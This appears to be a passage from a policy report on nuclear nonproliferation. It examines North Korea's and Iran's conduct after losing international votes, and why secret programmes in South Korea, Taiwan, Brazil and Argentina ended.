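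The DPRK government's *Official Statement of the Government of The DPR of Korea* (2003), dated 10 January, opens with American hostility and then the resolution of 6 January. It then cites the "axis of evil" speech, the lost oil and the threat of a pre-emptive nuclear attack. Some of these complaints were accurate. The oil had stopped, the reactors were years late and the speech was public.

Even so, the statements are weak evidence of why North Korea left. Article X requires a withdrawing government to describe a threat, so it will describe one whatever its real motive. North Korea was also addressing the United States, from which it wanted concessions, and other governments, whose support it hoped to win. Because it blamed everything on one American plan, its statements do not show which event mattered most.

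Some of what North Korea said was also untrue or very doubtful. In 2003 it declared that it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons", less than four years before its first nuclear test. In 1993 it had said that the two sites at Yongbyon had nothing to do with nuclear work, though satellites had photographed workers disguising them. Its actions when Washington offered talks or cut off oil are better evidence of its motives than either statement.

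### Was one day's notice enough?

The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but in January 2003 North Korea said its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it had only suspended its 1993 notice, with one day of the three months left to run (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005).

Article X does not mention suspending a notice. If a state could suspend its notice one day before the three months ended, it could later leave with a day's notice whenever it liked. *NPT Withdrawal*, by Bunn and Rhinelander, says the notice period exists to give the Security Council time to deal with a dangerous withdrawal. North Korea's method left the Council a single day. In 2003 the government also relied partly on new events, such as Bush's speech, which it could not have listed in its 1993 notice.

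But giving too little notice did not necessarily keep North Korea in the treaty. The lawyer Frederic Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, observes that Article X words notice as a promise, not as a condition of leaving. On that view, North Korea might have left immediately and owed compensation to any state harmed by the short notice. The withdrawal might instead have taken effect after the full three months. Other parties also could not easily reject North Korea's reasons for leaving, since Article X lets the departing state judge them.

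North Korea may have left the treaty on 11 January 2003, on 10 April, or not at all. Du Preez and Potter reported in April 2003 that most people took 10 April as the date. The IAEA Board declared on 12 February, during the three-month notice period, that the safeguards agreement was still binding. That declaration is consistent with North Korea leaving on 10 April or never leaving.

Whether North Korea's withdrawal took effect in January or April 2003 matters little now, but whether it left at all affects how lawyers judge its nuclear tests. If it is still a party, every test has broken its promise under the treaty not to make nuclear weapons. If it left, the tests did not break the NPT, though its earlier safeguards violations did.

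### Why the members never settled it

No institution is responsible for deciding North Korea's status under the treaty. The NPT has no secretariat or executive board, and its three depositaries, the United States, Russia and Britain, had issued no statement on the withdrawal by April 2003. At a meeting of the parties in Geneva that spring, the chair avoided a debate by keeping North Korea's nameplate himself.

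The treaty's members also have reason to avoid ruling on the withdrawal. If they accepted it, they would concede that a state can break the rules, leave when caught and then build a bomb without violating the treaty. If they rejected it, they would have to count a nuclear-armed state as a non-nuclear member. Leaving the question open lets them keep asking North Korea to return without deciding whether its withdrawal was valid.

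The IAEA's staff and Pyongyang read Article X, the treaty's withdrawal clause, very differently (Carnegie Endowment, 2011), and the agency has had to work around the disagreement. In 2011 its members adopted a compromise resolution that mentioned the earlier non-compliance finding only in the preamble. Peh and Park (2026) found still no consensus, and Finke treats the dispute as a caution for anyone writing an exit clause into an AI agreement.

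The other parties did little at first to punish the withdrawal itself. Russia and Cuba abstained when the IAEA Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, and Russia called the referral premature. China stalled a Council statement criticising North Korea. When the Council met on 9 April, a day before the three-month notice period ended, its members only "expressed their concern". They were also divided over the war in Iraq, and North Korea had warned that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war.

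The Council imposed wide-ranging sanctions five days after the 2006 test, with China and Russia voting in favour. In the same resolution, it demanded that North Korea "retract its announcement of withdrawal" and "return to" the treaty. The first demand suggests that North Korea had only announced its withdrawal, while the second suggests that it had already left.

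## How has Iran responded to votes against it?

Iran has usually responded to defeats openly, by restricting inspectors or enriching more uranium. It has lost at least fourteen contested votes at the IAEA Board since 2005 but was still in the NPT in early December 2026, whereas North Korea left the treaty after a handful of decisions against it.

### Secret work that came first

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970. It revived its nuclear programme in the 1980s, during a war in which Iraq attacked it with chemical weapons. In 1987 it bought designs from A. Q. Khan's network for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA reported in 2003 that Iran had concealed its enrichment work for eighteen years.

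An Iranian exile group revealed an unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Building it in secret did not clearly breach Iran's safeguards agreement, because Iran's arrangement with the IAEA at the time did not require it to declare a new plant until six months before bringing in nuclear material. Iran did break the agreement by experimenting with uranium it had never declared.

Iran also had an organised project to design a warhead. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that the project had ended in 2003, though some studies continued until 2009. The Board adopted its first resolutions on Iran in 2003 without a vote, so Iran had started and largely stopped the project before it lost a contested vote. The exposure of Natanz and the American invasion of Iraq are more likely reasons for the halt.

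The start of Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, is harder to date. Iran told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, a few days before the United States, Britain and France announced that they knew of it. Iran said it had chosen the site in the second half of 2007 because of threats of military attack, but satellite images showed construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Iran therefore began Fordow before the November 2009 vote that condemned it, but by its own account it chose the site after the Board's first votes and the first UN sanctions.

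In one case, a lost vote did make it easier for Iran to hide nuclear work. In March 2007, a day after the Security Council tightened its sanctions, Iran announced that it would no longer give early notice of new plants, as it had agreed to do in 2003. The IAEA replied that Iran could not cancel that commitment alone. The announcement was public, but it let builders work at Fordow for two years without a declaration.

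### Twelve votes and Iran's next steps

| Board vote | For–against–abstaining | Main decision or demand | What Iran did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22–1–12 | Finds non-compliance | Lets inspectors into a military site; parliament votes to end voluntary inspections if the Board refers Iran |
| February 2006 | 27–3–5 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | Ends voluntary inspections; starts small-scale enrichment at Natanz within days |
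| November 2009 | 25–3–6 | Stop building Fordow | Announces ten new enrichment plants; begins enriching to 20% in February |
| June 2020 | 25–2–7 | Open two suspected sites | Agrees in August to open both |
| June 2022 | 30–2–3 | Explain uranium traces | Removes 27 IAEA cameras |
| November 2022 | 26–2–5 | Explain the traces urgently | Starts enriching to 60% at Fordow five days later |
| June 2024 | 20–2–12 | Cooperate and readmit barred inspectors | Installs more advanced centrifuges at Fordow |
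| November 2024 | 19–3–12 | Asks the IAEA for a comprehensive report | Sharply raises output of 60% uranium |
| June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Finds non-compliance | Announces another enrichment plant; Israel attacks the next day |
| November 2025 | 19–3–12 | Account for the uranium stock | Formally ends an inspection agreement made in Cairo |
| June 2026 | 21–3–10 | Account for the stock and open bombed sites | Says existing cooperation will continue |
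| September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | Lawmakers submit a withdrawal bill 11 days later |

The Board also censured Iran in 2011 and 2012, by even larger majorities. Russia and China voted to report Iran in 2006 but have opposed every resolution since 2020. Support for the Western resolutions fell from 30 votes in June 2022 to 19 in November 2024 and has recovered only slightly.

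Most of Iran's responses were open. Inspectors knew which cameras Iran had removed, and they measured and reported the enrichment at Fordow. Open steps put pressure on the governments that sponsored the vote, and Iran can offer to reverse them in later talks. Open enrichment is also a form of hedging.

The plant that Iran announced on 12 June 2025 is a partial exception. Iran presented it as an answer to the non-compliance finding, but its nuclear chief said the plant was already built, so work on it must have started before the vote. Inspectors were due to visit the Isfahan site on the day the Israeli strikes began. They had to cancel, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

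### Did the votes cause the escalation?

The vote of November 2024 is the best evidence that votes against Iran sometimes led it to expand enrichment. Days before the vote, Iran offered to stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60%, and inspectors confirmed that it had begun preparing to do so. Diplomats understood the offer to depend on the Board passing no resolution. Western governments went ahead with the resolution, and in early December Iran increased its production of 60% uranium several times over.

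Iran reacted less strongly to other votes. About ten weeks after the June 2020 resolution, it agreed to give inspectors the access they wanted to two sites. The demand was narrow, and the events at the sites were nearly twenty years old, so Iran gave up little by agreeing.

Iran's largest steps followed attacks and sanctions. In January 2021, it enriched uranium to 20% for the first time since the 2015 nuclear deal, and that February it ended voluntary inspections for a second time. Parliament had ordered both measures after the assassination of the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the old warhead project. Iran began enriching to 60% in April 2021, within a week of an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. No Board vote came shortly before any of these steps. Iran began making 60% uranium at Fordow in 2022 after losing a vote, but it had already been doing so elsewhere for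 a year and a half.

The two votes of 2026 are difficult to interpret because Iran was at war. The Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reported that the United States carried out airstrikes on Iran on 10 June, the day of the first vote. Twelve days later an Iranian spokesman said cooperation would continue under the existing framework, with no new commitments, according to *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. Four days before that statement, Iran had signed a memorandum with Washington on ending the war, which probably explains the mild reply better than anything in the resolution.

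In September, Iran warned two days before the vote that it would retaliate. Its mission's first reaction to the vote did not mention retaliation, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Iran even let inspectors into its Bushehr power station from 12 to 15 September, starting three days after it lost the vote.

### The 2015 deal

The longest pause in Iran's escalation came from a bargain. In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union (EU). It accepted these limits, among others:

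- about 6,100 installed centrifuges, down from about 19,000;
- enrichment to no more than 3.67% for fifteen years;
- a stock of no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, after it had shipped about 11 tonnes to Russia;
- no enrichment at Fordow for fifteen years;
- voluntary application of the Additional Protocol, with extra monitoring of centrifuge production and uranium mines.

In return, the other parties lifted most nuclear-related sanctions in January 2016. The US government estimated that Iran would now need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal. The deal therefore left Iran some ability to hedge but gave other governments much more time to react.

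Iran also agreed to a procedure in which it could be outvoted. If it refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, a commission of the eight parties could order it to comply if five members voted to do so. The United States, the three European governments and the EU held five votes between them, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block an order. The process would take at most 24 days. The parties never used it, so nobody knows whether Iran would have obeyed.

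IAEA reports repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, although it twice slightly exceeded the limit on heavy water, which some reactors use. Its compliance supports the view that a state will give up part of a valued technology if it gains enough and inspectors can check. Critics replied that Iran could wait for the main limits to expire. Iran had also been less than honest about its past nuclear work. In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of warhead documents from a Tehran warehouse, and inspectors later found uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran could obey the limits that inspectors measured and still hide old work that might embarrass it.

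President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, which also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. By late 2019, Iranian oil exports had fallen by at least three-quarters. European governments promised to protect trade with Iran but could not persuade many firms to risk losing the American market.

Iran kept to the limits for about another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the caps on its uranium stock and enrichment level, and it announced further breaches every two months until January 2020. It had lost the benefits for which it had accepted the limits, but nobody had outvoted it during this time. Its gradual steps gave the Europeans repeated chances to restore those benefits.

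### Sanctions that no veto could stop

The 2015 deal's negotiators wanted to be able to restore the old UN sanctions even if Russia or China objected. Resolution 2231 therefore let any party to the deal report that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

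Britain, France and Germany gave this notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the return of sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but judged that Iran had not done enough. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, short of the nine needed. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also got four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, three weeks before the power to restore them would have expired.

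Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid, which made the sanctions easier to evade. Iran recalled its ambassadors from the three European capitals. It stayed in the NPT, although its foreign minister had threatened in January 2020 that it would leave if the Europeans took the case to the Security Council, as they had now done.

### Two wars and the loss of inspection

In twelve days in June 2025, Israeli and US strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known operating enrichment plants, doing more damage to its programme than any sanctions could. In July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, gives Iran's reasons as security and the IAEA's failure to condemn the strikes.

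The Cairo agreement of September 2025 was meant to restore inspections in stages. It led to visits to undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. Iran ended the agreement after the November vote. By then it had achieved little, and Iranian officials had called it void once the UN sanctions returned.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and other senior officials. They aimed mainly at commanders, air defences, missile launchers and airfields. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that they also hit nuclear facilities, but on a much smaller scale than in 2025. The June memorandum allowed sixty days to negotiate a final settlement, and the deadline passed on 17 August without one. The United States carried out new strikes in early November, according to Euronews' *US launches new strikes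 on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026). On 1 December Trump said he no longer needed a deal, and Iranian officials promised to force an end to the American naval blockade, Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026) reported.

IAEA inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since June 2025 and cannot say what happened to Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Under the agency's guidelines, they should check such material every month. The agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. In the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, it inspected only Bushehr.

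Iran argues that inspection has become dangerous. In a statement to IAEA members in November, it said it had no "solid guarantee" that the United States, as a Board member, would not use inspection data for further attacks. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* also reports the Western reply that no technical obstacle prevents access and that Iran is "stonewalling". Both sides could be right, because Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between monitoring and security is unusually severe for a country whose inspected sites have been bombed, but Iran would make the same argument if it wanted to hide its uranium.

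The referral of September 2026 has not changed this. After the 2006 referral, the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it refused. Russia and China would probably veto similar action now, and the main UN sanctions had already returned a year before the new referral. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in late September that Iran would accept verification only as part of a wider agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

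### The withdrawal bills

Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill on leaving the NPT to the board that manages parliament's business on 20 September 2026, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). The day before, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had said that the country was undecided and that its choice would depend on American behaviour. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) adds that he still considered Iran bound by Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons but did not know what would happen in the future.

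Rezaei was more specific at the start of November. He suggested that Iran could leave the NPT if hostilities resumed, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume*, 2026). The United States struck again within a week, but Iran did not leave. Iranian leaders may not have counted limited strikes as a resumption of the war, or the warning may have been a bluff.

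Pressure within Iran to leave the NPT continued. Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) reported calls from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, to reconsider membership of the treaty. A senior member of parliament then called withdrawal a "serious national demand". The same day, the foreign ministry said Iran would honour its treaty obligations as long as it remained a party.

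By 23 November there were several bills. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said lawmakers could act urgently once the country's leaders agreed, according to RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. Russian state media quoted the foreign ministry as saying on 23 November that Iran had made no decision, and Iran had not announced one by early December.

The Board's September vote may have prompted the first bill, which came soon afterwards. But the bill's supporters mostly cite the attacks. They have a legal reason as well as a political one, because bombing fits Article X's requirement of "extraordinary events" far better than a lost vote does.

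### Why had Iran not left?

The simplest explanation for Iran staying in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is that it could already do most of what it wanted as a member, including enriching uranium close to weapons grade. Since 2025 it has also kept inspectors out of its most important sites. The IAEA regards this as a breach, but Iran has done it without giving up its legal claim to peaceful nuclear technology.

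Iran would also lose support if it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia supplies fuel for Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr, and both Russia and China have defended Iran by arguing that Western governments were misusing IAEA procedures. They would find it harder to make that argument for a country that had given notice of withdrawal. North Korea had fewer civilian benefits to lose by leaving, and its neighbours feared that attacking it would start a war on the Korean peninsula.

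For years, Iranian officials have raised the possibility of leaving the NPT, and each new withdrawal bill gives them a concession to offer Washington. The threat is useful only until Iran carries it out. This fits von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's finding that governments rarely act on threats to withdraw, though their data do not cover the NPT.

Before June 2025, fear of attack was probably a strong reason for Iran to stay in the treaty. Withdrawal would have looked like a decision to build a bomb, and the three months' notice would have given Israel and the United States time to strike first. The attacks that month weakened that reason, because they came while Iran was still a member and had inspectors in the country. The attacks also made nuclear weapons look more valuable as protection, much as the raid on Osirak did for Iraq.

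The attacks made leaving harder in other ways. Iran lost the plants that could have quickly turned its uranium into weapons material, and its enemies have shown that they can find and hit both buildings and people. In the model's terms, the attacks raised both the value of the technology (W), which gives a state more reason to want a bomb, and the chance that others would stop an open programme (x), which gives it less reason to announce one.

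Iran's conduct fits this so far, since it has neither left the treaty nor let inspectors back. It also fits a government that is undecided, or one that cannot safely dig up its uranium while American aircraft are overhead. Whether Iran has begun a new secret weapons programme is unknown. The attacks removed much of its known capacity for one, but also ended the inspections most likely to detect it.

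## Does being outvoted cause secret programmes?

By 2003 Iran had hidden nuclear work for eighteen years, and it lost its first contested vote at the IAEA only in 2005. None of the other programmes in the table below began after a lost vote on the technology either. A list of only the best-known cases would omit the last four states in the table, because they stopped short of a bomb.

| Programme | Secret work began | Lost vote | Other obstacles | Response | Outcome |
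|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic | 1943; crash effort from 1945 | December 1946 | American secrecy | Hid, breaking no treaty | Tested in 1949 |
| Soviet biological | 1928; expanded from 1971 | None | None | Hid inside the treaty | Admitted in 1992; doubts remain |
| Iraq | Late 1981 | April 1991 | French refusal; Israeli air raid | Hid inside the NPT | Dismantled after a lost war |
| Libya | Early 1980s | March 2004 | Refusals by suppliers | Hid inside the NPT | Renounced in December 2003 |
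| South Africa | 1971 | 1977 | Fuel cut-off | Hid outside the NPT | Dismantled from 1990 |
| India | Before 1974 | September 1996 | Permanent exclusion from nuclear-weapon status | Tested in 1998 | Kept its weapons |
| North Korea | By 1989 | 1993 | Promised reactors never arrived | Hid, then left the NPT | Tested in 2006 |
| Iran | Mid-1980s | September 2005 | Sanctions, sabotage, air strikes | Hid, then escalated openly | Unresolved |
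| South Korea | 1972; expanded from 1974 | None | American, Canadian and French pressure | Hid, then complied | Suspended in December 1976 |
| Taiwan | Late 1960s | 1971, over membership | American pressure | Hid, then complied | Stopped in 1977 and again in 1988 |
| Argentina | 1978 | None | Restricted supplies | Hid outside the NPT | Disclosed in 1983; joint inspection from 1991 |
| Brazil | About 1979 | None | American pressure on its supplier | Hid outside the NPT | Disclosed in 1990; joint inspection from 1991 |

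### What the order of events can show

A lost vote cannot have caused a programme that was already running, unless the government expected to lose. Governments sometimes act on such expectations, as India seems to have done when it prepared a test in 1995. But Iraq is very unlikely to have started its programme in 1981 because it foresaw a Security Council decision of 1991.

For votes at the IAEA, the order of events is weak evidence on whether being outvoted causes secret programmes. The Board finds a state non-compliant after inspectors report a breach, so the forbidden work has to come before the vote. By the end of 2011 the Board had made this finding against six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All six would have broken the rules before losing the vote even if defeat often drove states into secrecy.

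A proper test requires votes that deny a state something it was previously free to do. For nuclear weapons there are only two rough examples, the UN commission's vote in 1946 and the General Assembly's adoption of the test ban in 1996. Neither decision bound the outvoted state, which in both cases already had the programme in question. No lost vote is known to have started a secret programme, but there have been almost no votes that could have.

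The table also lists programmes and any votes that preceded them, so it can't show what share of outvoted states go on to build in secret. Anyone designing an approval regime needs that figure, and calculating it would require a list of all lost votes, including those that no secret programme followed.

### Speeding up, exposing and excusing

Votes have affected programmes that already existed. The best evidence that a vote can speed one up is that Iran openly increased enrichment after the Board's November 2024 resolution.

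The Security Council's decision on Iraq in April 1991 gave inspectors new powers to search, which exposed a secret programme. After a vote like this, anyone who dates programmes by when they became public can wrongly conclude that the programme began after the vote.

A vote can also give a government a pretext for something it has already prepared. Iran answered the June 2025 finding by announcing an enrichment plant it had already built. North Korea cited a Board resolution when it left the NPT in January 2003, two weeks after ordering the inspectors out. The vote may still have affected the timing of the announcement. Construction, purchases and draft laws from before the vote are the best signs of a pretext, since a government will blame the vote whether or not it caused the decision.

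### The same obstacle, five outcomes

Refused supplies and air strikes are more likely than being outvoted to have pushed states to hide nuclear work. Iraq turned to hidden plants after Israel bombed a reactor that foreigners could monitor, and Brazil and Argentina secretly built their own plants when they could not freely buy what they wanted.

But states that faced the same obstacle behaved differently. In the 1970s the United States tried to stop other countries from selling enrichment or reprocessing technology (reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel) to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. The political scientist Nicholas Miller concludes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that it at least partly succeeded in every case, by preventing the sale or adding inspections. South Korea and Taiwan later gave up their secret work. Brazil built plants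 in secret and then opened them to inspection, while Pakistan built a bomb. Iran bought centrifuge designs on the black market in 1987, eight years after its revolution.

### South Korea

South Korea's nuclear weapons programme grew out of doubts about its ally, the United States. In 1970 the United States decided to withdraw about 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from the country. President Park Chung-hee concluded that the United States might abandon South Korea if wider US interests required it, according to research cited in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified papers.

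Park's secret effort was called Project 890. *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* (Hayes, Moon and Bruce, 2011) describes it using a 1978 CIA report. One physicist, helped by an explosives technician, had worked on a weapon design since 1972. Park approved a full design effort in December 1974, and about fifty scientists and technicians joined it. More than 250 people worked on a missile to carry the warhead. South Korea planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France to obtain plutonium.

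South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, while this was happening, largely because Canada had made ratification a condition of selling it a reactor. Its membership, like Libya's, was therefore poor evidence of its intentions.

American officials had noticed the programme by the autumn of 1974. They enlisted Canada and France. The French representative at the IAEA told them that reprocessing plants made little money and that France would accept a cancellation if the manufacturer was compensated. South Korean ministers resisted at first and complained that Japan was allowed the same technology. In October 1975 their ambassador in Washington argued that the French plant was too small to make weapons material. When the deputy secretary of state, Robert Ingersoll, replied that it could produce 20 kg of plutonium in a year, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs, the ambassador admitted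 that this was "devastating".

South Korea dropped the French plant in January 1976 and suspended Project 890 in December. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, agreed with his Canadian counterpart that they had struck a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. That judgement was premature, as Park let the missile work resume in September 1977, after President Carter had ordered American nuclear weapons and another infantry division out of South Korea that January. By June 1978 the CIA could find no sign of weapon design, enrichment or reprocessing, though the researchers still hoped to keep the nuclear option open. A new government closed the institutes involved in 1982, according to Han (2020) in *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons*.

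American threats mattered. US officials told Park's ministers that the programme endangered the alliance, and that Washington might stop supporting South Korea's nuclear power stations. But Hayes and colleagues give more weight to reassurance. After North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at the border in August 1976, the United States sent warships and flew daily practice runs with B-52 bombers, a bigger show of force than Park had expected. Project 890 was also going badly because its warhead team squabbled and made little progress.

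These influences all came within about eighteen months, so nobody can say which was decisive. But the threats and the reassurance both came from Washington, which could threaten to withdraw the protection Park feared losing and could also make that protection more believable. The IAEA Board can condemn a state but has no military forces to protect it.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is the only one of these four states that lost an important vote. In October 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions, and the IAEA excluded Taiwan that December. Taiwan's military had already begun planning a weapons programme in the late 1960s, after China's first nuclear test in 1964, so the vote did not start it. After its expulsion, Taiwan still let the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States.

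Taiwan bought a Canadian research reactor of the type that India used to make plutonium for its 1974 test. The United States forced Taiwan to halt its reprocessing work in 1976 and 1977, but some of it later resumed in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, left for the United States with evidence of the work. Washington then made Taiwan shut down the reactor permanently.

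Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, uses Taiwan to show that a credible threat of sanctions can stop a running programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book, the political scientist Julia Macdonald suggests other reasons why Taiwan held out for so long. Taiwan may have believed the threats but expected Washington to abandon it anyway, or it may have thought it could hide the work. If it feared abandonment, threats alone would have given it little reason to stop.

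### Argentina and Brazil

Brazil agreed in 1975 to buy reactors and enrichment and reprocessing technology from West Germany. The United States objected, and the sale came with strict inspections. The enrichment method Brazil received also turned out to be impractical. Around 1979 its armed forces began a parallel programme that no foreign inspector could visit. The navy developed centrifuges, and the air force dug a shaft suitable for a nuclear test, about 300 metres deep, at a base in the Amazon. Brazil had not joined the NPT, so it had no general duty to declare this work.

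Argentina, also outside the NPT, began building an enrichment plant in secret in 1978 and announced it in November 1983. Scholars still disagree about whether Argentina ever meant to make a bomb.

Elected civilians replaced the military governments of Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. Brazil's secret work continued for a time under civilian rule. A newspaper revealed the test shaft in 1986, but a new president, Fernando Collor de Mello, publicly sealed it and disclosed the military's plans only in September 1990. By then the two countries' presidents had visited each other's enrichment plants. In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil created a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. They accepted full IAEA inspection that December. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

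Argentina and Brazil gave up secrecy and the option of a nuclear test, but they kept their enrichment technology and so could still hedge. They had long rejected the NPT as discriminatory, whereas joint inspection treated them as equals, and each saw as much of the other's programme as it revealed of its own. Inspection was also easier to accept because they were rivals for influence who had not fought each other since the nineteenth century. Iran and Israel could copy the inspection arrangements, but they lack the relationship that made them tolerable.

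### Why these states gave way

South Korea and Taiwan gave in while the same rulers or ruling party remained in power, because they depended on one country for their defence. Argentina and Brazil depended less on any patron, and American pressure had helped to push Brazil into working in secret. They changed policy after new governments took office and their rivalry eased. Iraq, Libya and North Korea had neither a protector willing to punish them for cheating nor a new government that wanted to stop. Pakistan depended on the United States, but Washington sheltered its programme in the 1980s.

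A patron's leverage may also be weaker now. South Korea was a dictatorship under Park but is now a democracy where building a bomb has considerable support. *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation* (2025) argues that coercing a fellow democracy violates the United States' own principles and gives other allies a reason to hedge. Threats also work only if a state expects to be better off giving way. Miller (2019) therefore urged Washington to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful when a state accepts a deal.

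### Counting the states that stopped

Wider datasets help correct for the attention that failures receive. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counted 31 countries that had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen of them launched one and ten acquired weapons, so nearly half dropped the idea before launching a programme. The line between exploring and launching is unclear enough that the summary by Bleek's other publisher gives sixteen launches.

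Many more countries have been able to build a bomb than have built one. Thirty-one countries developed the capacity to make weapons material between 1939 and 2012, according to a separate count of enrichment and reprocessing plants that includes secret ones. Only ten of them built weapons. Using another scholar's coding, Miller lists 28 countries that ran or were building nuclear power stations between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued a bomb. Seventeen countries pursued one after 1954, and only five of them had started a power programme first.

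Miller thinks a nuclear power programme can restrain a state from building a bomb. It gives foreign spies more to watch, and it makes sanctions more painful because most reactors run on imported fuel. A state determined to build a bomb may therefore do better without a power programme.

### Threats that work before anyone sees them

Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions work mostly by deterring governments from starting weapons programmes. A government that depends on American trade, aid or troops will expect sanctions to hurt and may never start one. Those that start anyway mostly have little to lose, so sanctions seldom stop them. By Miller's count, sanctions imposed after a programme had started succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases, or about 14%.

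To test this, Nicholas Miller analysed a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. In the late 1970s the United States passed laws that made its threats credible, and from then on states that depended on it were less likely to start weapons programmes. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards. South Korea and Taiwan fit the argument because they started their programmes before those laws and did not expect to be punished.

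The timing leaves room for other explanations. The NPT took effect in 1970, and the main nuclear exporters began to coordinate their controls in the middle of that decade. Miller's result holds when he controls for NPT membership. In the reviews collected by Saunders and colleagues, Matthew Fuhrmann replies that the treaty's mere existence may have changed the expectations of members and non-members alike. That effect is hard to separate statistically from the effect of the American laws, because the treaty and the laws were in force over almost the same period.

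Another reviewer, Andrew Coe, doubts Miller's claim that rewards work less well than sanctions. France and Pakistan did not respond to American rewards, but both expected to receive them whether or not they stopped their nuclear programmes.

Miller's work suggests looking at whom an outvoted state depends on. A state that relies on a leading member of the majority has much to lose by cheating. One that trades little with the majority and provides its own defence has already shown that it can live with disapproval.

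### Why many programmes fail on their own

Outside pressure only partly explains why some programmes ended without a bomb. In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) finds that all seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten more that launched projects after 1970, only three succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Six failed, and Iran still has no bomb.

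Hymans blames bad management for the slowdown in later bomb projects. Building a bomb takes years of willing cooperation among specialists, and the later projects mostly belonged to rulers who relied on fear and greed. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The scientist thought it would take two years but was afraid to say more than one, and Kamil gave him 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first test. Hymans argues that export controls cannot be the whole explanation, because governments enforced them seriously only in the 1990s, about twenty years after the slowdown began.

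The quality of management is hard to measure, as Hymans concedes, and failed projects tend to look badly run in hindsight. Hymans thinks Iraq's programme, for example, had crumbled from within by 1991, while Miller puts it only a few years from a crude weapon. Still, Hymans's argument matters for the table's last column, because Park might have found American pressure easier to resist if South Korea's warhead team had been close to success.

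### What the data leave out

None of these studies records whether a state had lost a vote before it started a weapons programme. Adding that information would not help much, because such programmes are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that states had recently lost a relevant vote in 1% of the years studied, and that losing one doubled the chance of starting a programme. There would still be about a 71% chance that none of 17 programmes followed a lost vote. Even if losing a vote made a programme ten times as likely, that chance would be about 20%.

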